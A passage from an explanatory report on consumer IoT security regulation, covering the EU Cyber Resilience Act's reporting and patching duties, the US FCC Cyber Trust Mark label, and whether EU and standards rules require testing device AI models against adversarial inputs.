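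The Act classes security cameras, baby monitors, door locks, home assistants and routers as "important products". Their makers must use an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards in full. Makers of most other devices can assess their own products.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that reporting duties have already begun. A maker that learns of an exploited flaw must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Makers send these reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Before these duties began, disclosure was mainly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden.

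The largest gap concerns older devices. The reporting duty covers products sold before December 2027, but the duty to fix flaws covers them only if the maker substantially modifies them after that date. If criminals attack an old camera or a router like D-Link's in Europe next year, the maker will have to tell the authorities and the affected users, but the Act won't require it to release a patch.

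### The American label

The United States has chosen a voluntary cybersecurity label for consumer devices, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) explains the choice as a way to win industry's cooperation, and quotes the trade association CEDIA, which argued that the programme had to be voluntary to gain momentum.

The FCC's Cyber Trust Mark program has made little progress so far. UL Solutions, the company that was to lead the work, withdrew in December 2025 (FCC, 2026) after FCC chairman Brendan Carr raised concerns about its ties to China. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, disputed those concerns, arguing in Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) that the FCC could have required UL to test outside China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking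 More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* reports a similar objection from Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, who doubted the need for a pause.

In April 2026 the FCC named the ioXt Alliance as the replacement (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026), and in October it published detailed proposals for the Cyber Trust Mark label. Makers would have to renew the label every three years, and administrators would test samples of products already on sale (The Legal 500, *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, 2026). The FCC's notice was due to appear in the official register on 23 November (Geller, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, 2026), which gives the public until about 23 December to comment. A second consultation, on the technical standards, is still to come.

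Even a successful label would not cover cars, medical devices or industrial equipment, and the makers of the worst TV boxes have no reason to apply for it.

### Whether anyone must test the model

Guidance for devices and guidance for AI have developed separately. ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices, covers topics such as passwords, updates and secure storage. The UK's three requirements follow its first three topics. The ETSI standard also covers validation of the data a device receives, but that wouldn't catch an adversarial input. A camera frame that contains a deceptive patch has the right size and format, and every value is between 0 and 255, so it passes as valid data. NIST's baseline for devices covers identification, configuration, data protection, access, updates and awareness of the device's security state, but not deceived models.

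The AI guidance covers the adversarial attacks that the device guidance leaves out. NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, describes adversarial inputs and the limits of the defences against them, but imposes no duties. ETSI EN 304 223, a newer standard for AI security, requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, security-test models before release, and treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. However, the standard is voluntary, and it doesn't specify a particular attack or a pass mark for testing a camera's person detector.

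Among binding rules, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests against adversarial attacks. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 15* says that makers of high-risk systems must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to threats that include inputs designed to make a model err. A maker could hardly show that its measures work without testing them. A compliance guide from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, accordingly calls for recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard these duties are to apply in practice.

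Most household devices will probably fall outside the high-risk category. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the amendment, AI used only for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A doorbell camera that only detects visitors therefore probably isn't high-risk, but one that identifies strangers by their faces might be. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements for robots that count as machinery, and these are due to apply by August 2028.

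The two EU laws also overlap. A high-risk product that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, which cover adversarial examples. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements don't mention adversarial inputs, but the maker is still expected to address them. The Act's preamble says that the risk assessment for such a product should take adversarial attacks into account, and the maker must show in its declaration of conformity that it has reached the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. How strict this is will depend on what assessors accept as proof.

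The Cyber Resilience Act arguably already covers inputs that deceive a model. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a camera's detector that any burglar can fool with a known pattern seems to fit. The Act also requires regular security tests. On this reading, a maker that knew of such a pattern could not sell the camera unchanged after December 2027. No authority appears to have adopted this reading, and a maker could reply that every known detector has such weaknesses. So, as of December 2026, no rule clearly requires the maker of an ordinary connected device to test its model against adversarial inputs.

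### Cost, old devices and enforcement

Makers mostly complain about paperwork and legal risk. The industry association AAVIT objects that one incident can trigger parallel reports under several EU laws, and wants a single report instead. In the United States, The Legal 500 warns that a maker who uses the label makes a public claim about security, and the FCC has offered no protection from lawsuits if the claim is wrong.

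Support also costs small makers more per unit. If a team that maintains one product costs €500,000 a year, five years of support adds €2.50 to the cost of each unit in a fleet of a million, but €1,250 if the maker sells only 2,000. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that long support has the side effect of favouring large, uniform fleets, where a single flaw spreads furthest. The Cyber Resilience Act makes some concessions to small firms. For example, authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, and must consider a firm's size when setting other fines.

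Some manufacturers want buyers to be able to see which products meet security rules. LG Electronics USA (2026) supports the American label because it expects customers to reward secure products, though a large company can also afford the tests more easily than its cheaper rivals. Australia already has compulsory minimum standards, and a label is due there in 2027. The label's promoters complain in iTnews' *You meet the security standard. Shame no one can see it* that buyers can't tell which products comply, so careless competitors can make the same claims. The promoters have an interest in saying this because they are recruiting companies for the scheme, but the complaint is plausible, since a shopper can't inspect a camera's update system.

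Enforcement in Europe has barely started. In late June 2026, less than three months before reporting became compulsory, the reporting platform was still not running, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), an unofficial guide. Authorities' powers under the Act include coordinated inspections, for which officials can buy products under a false identity. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of that size would worry an established camera brand much more than a seller of infected TV boxes that has no office in Europe and can reopen next week under another name. For such sellers, authorities will have to act against importers and distributors instead.
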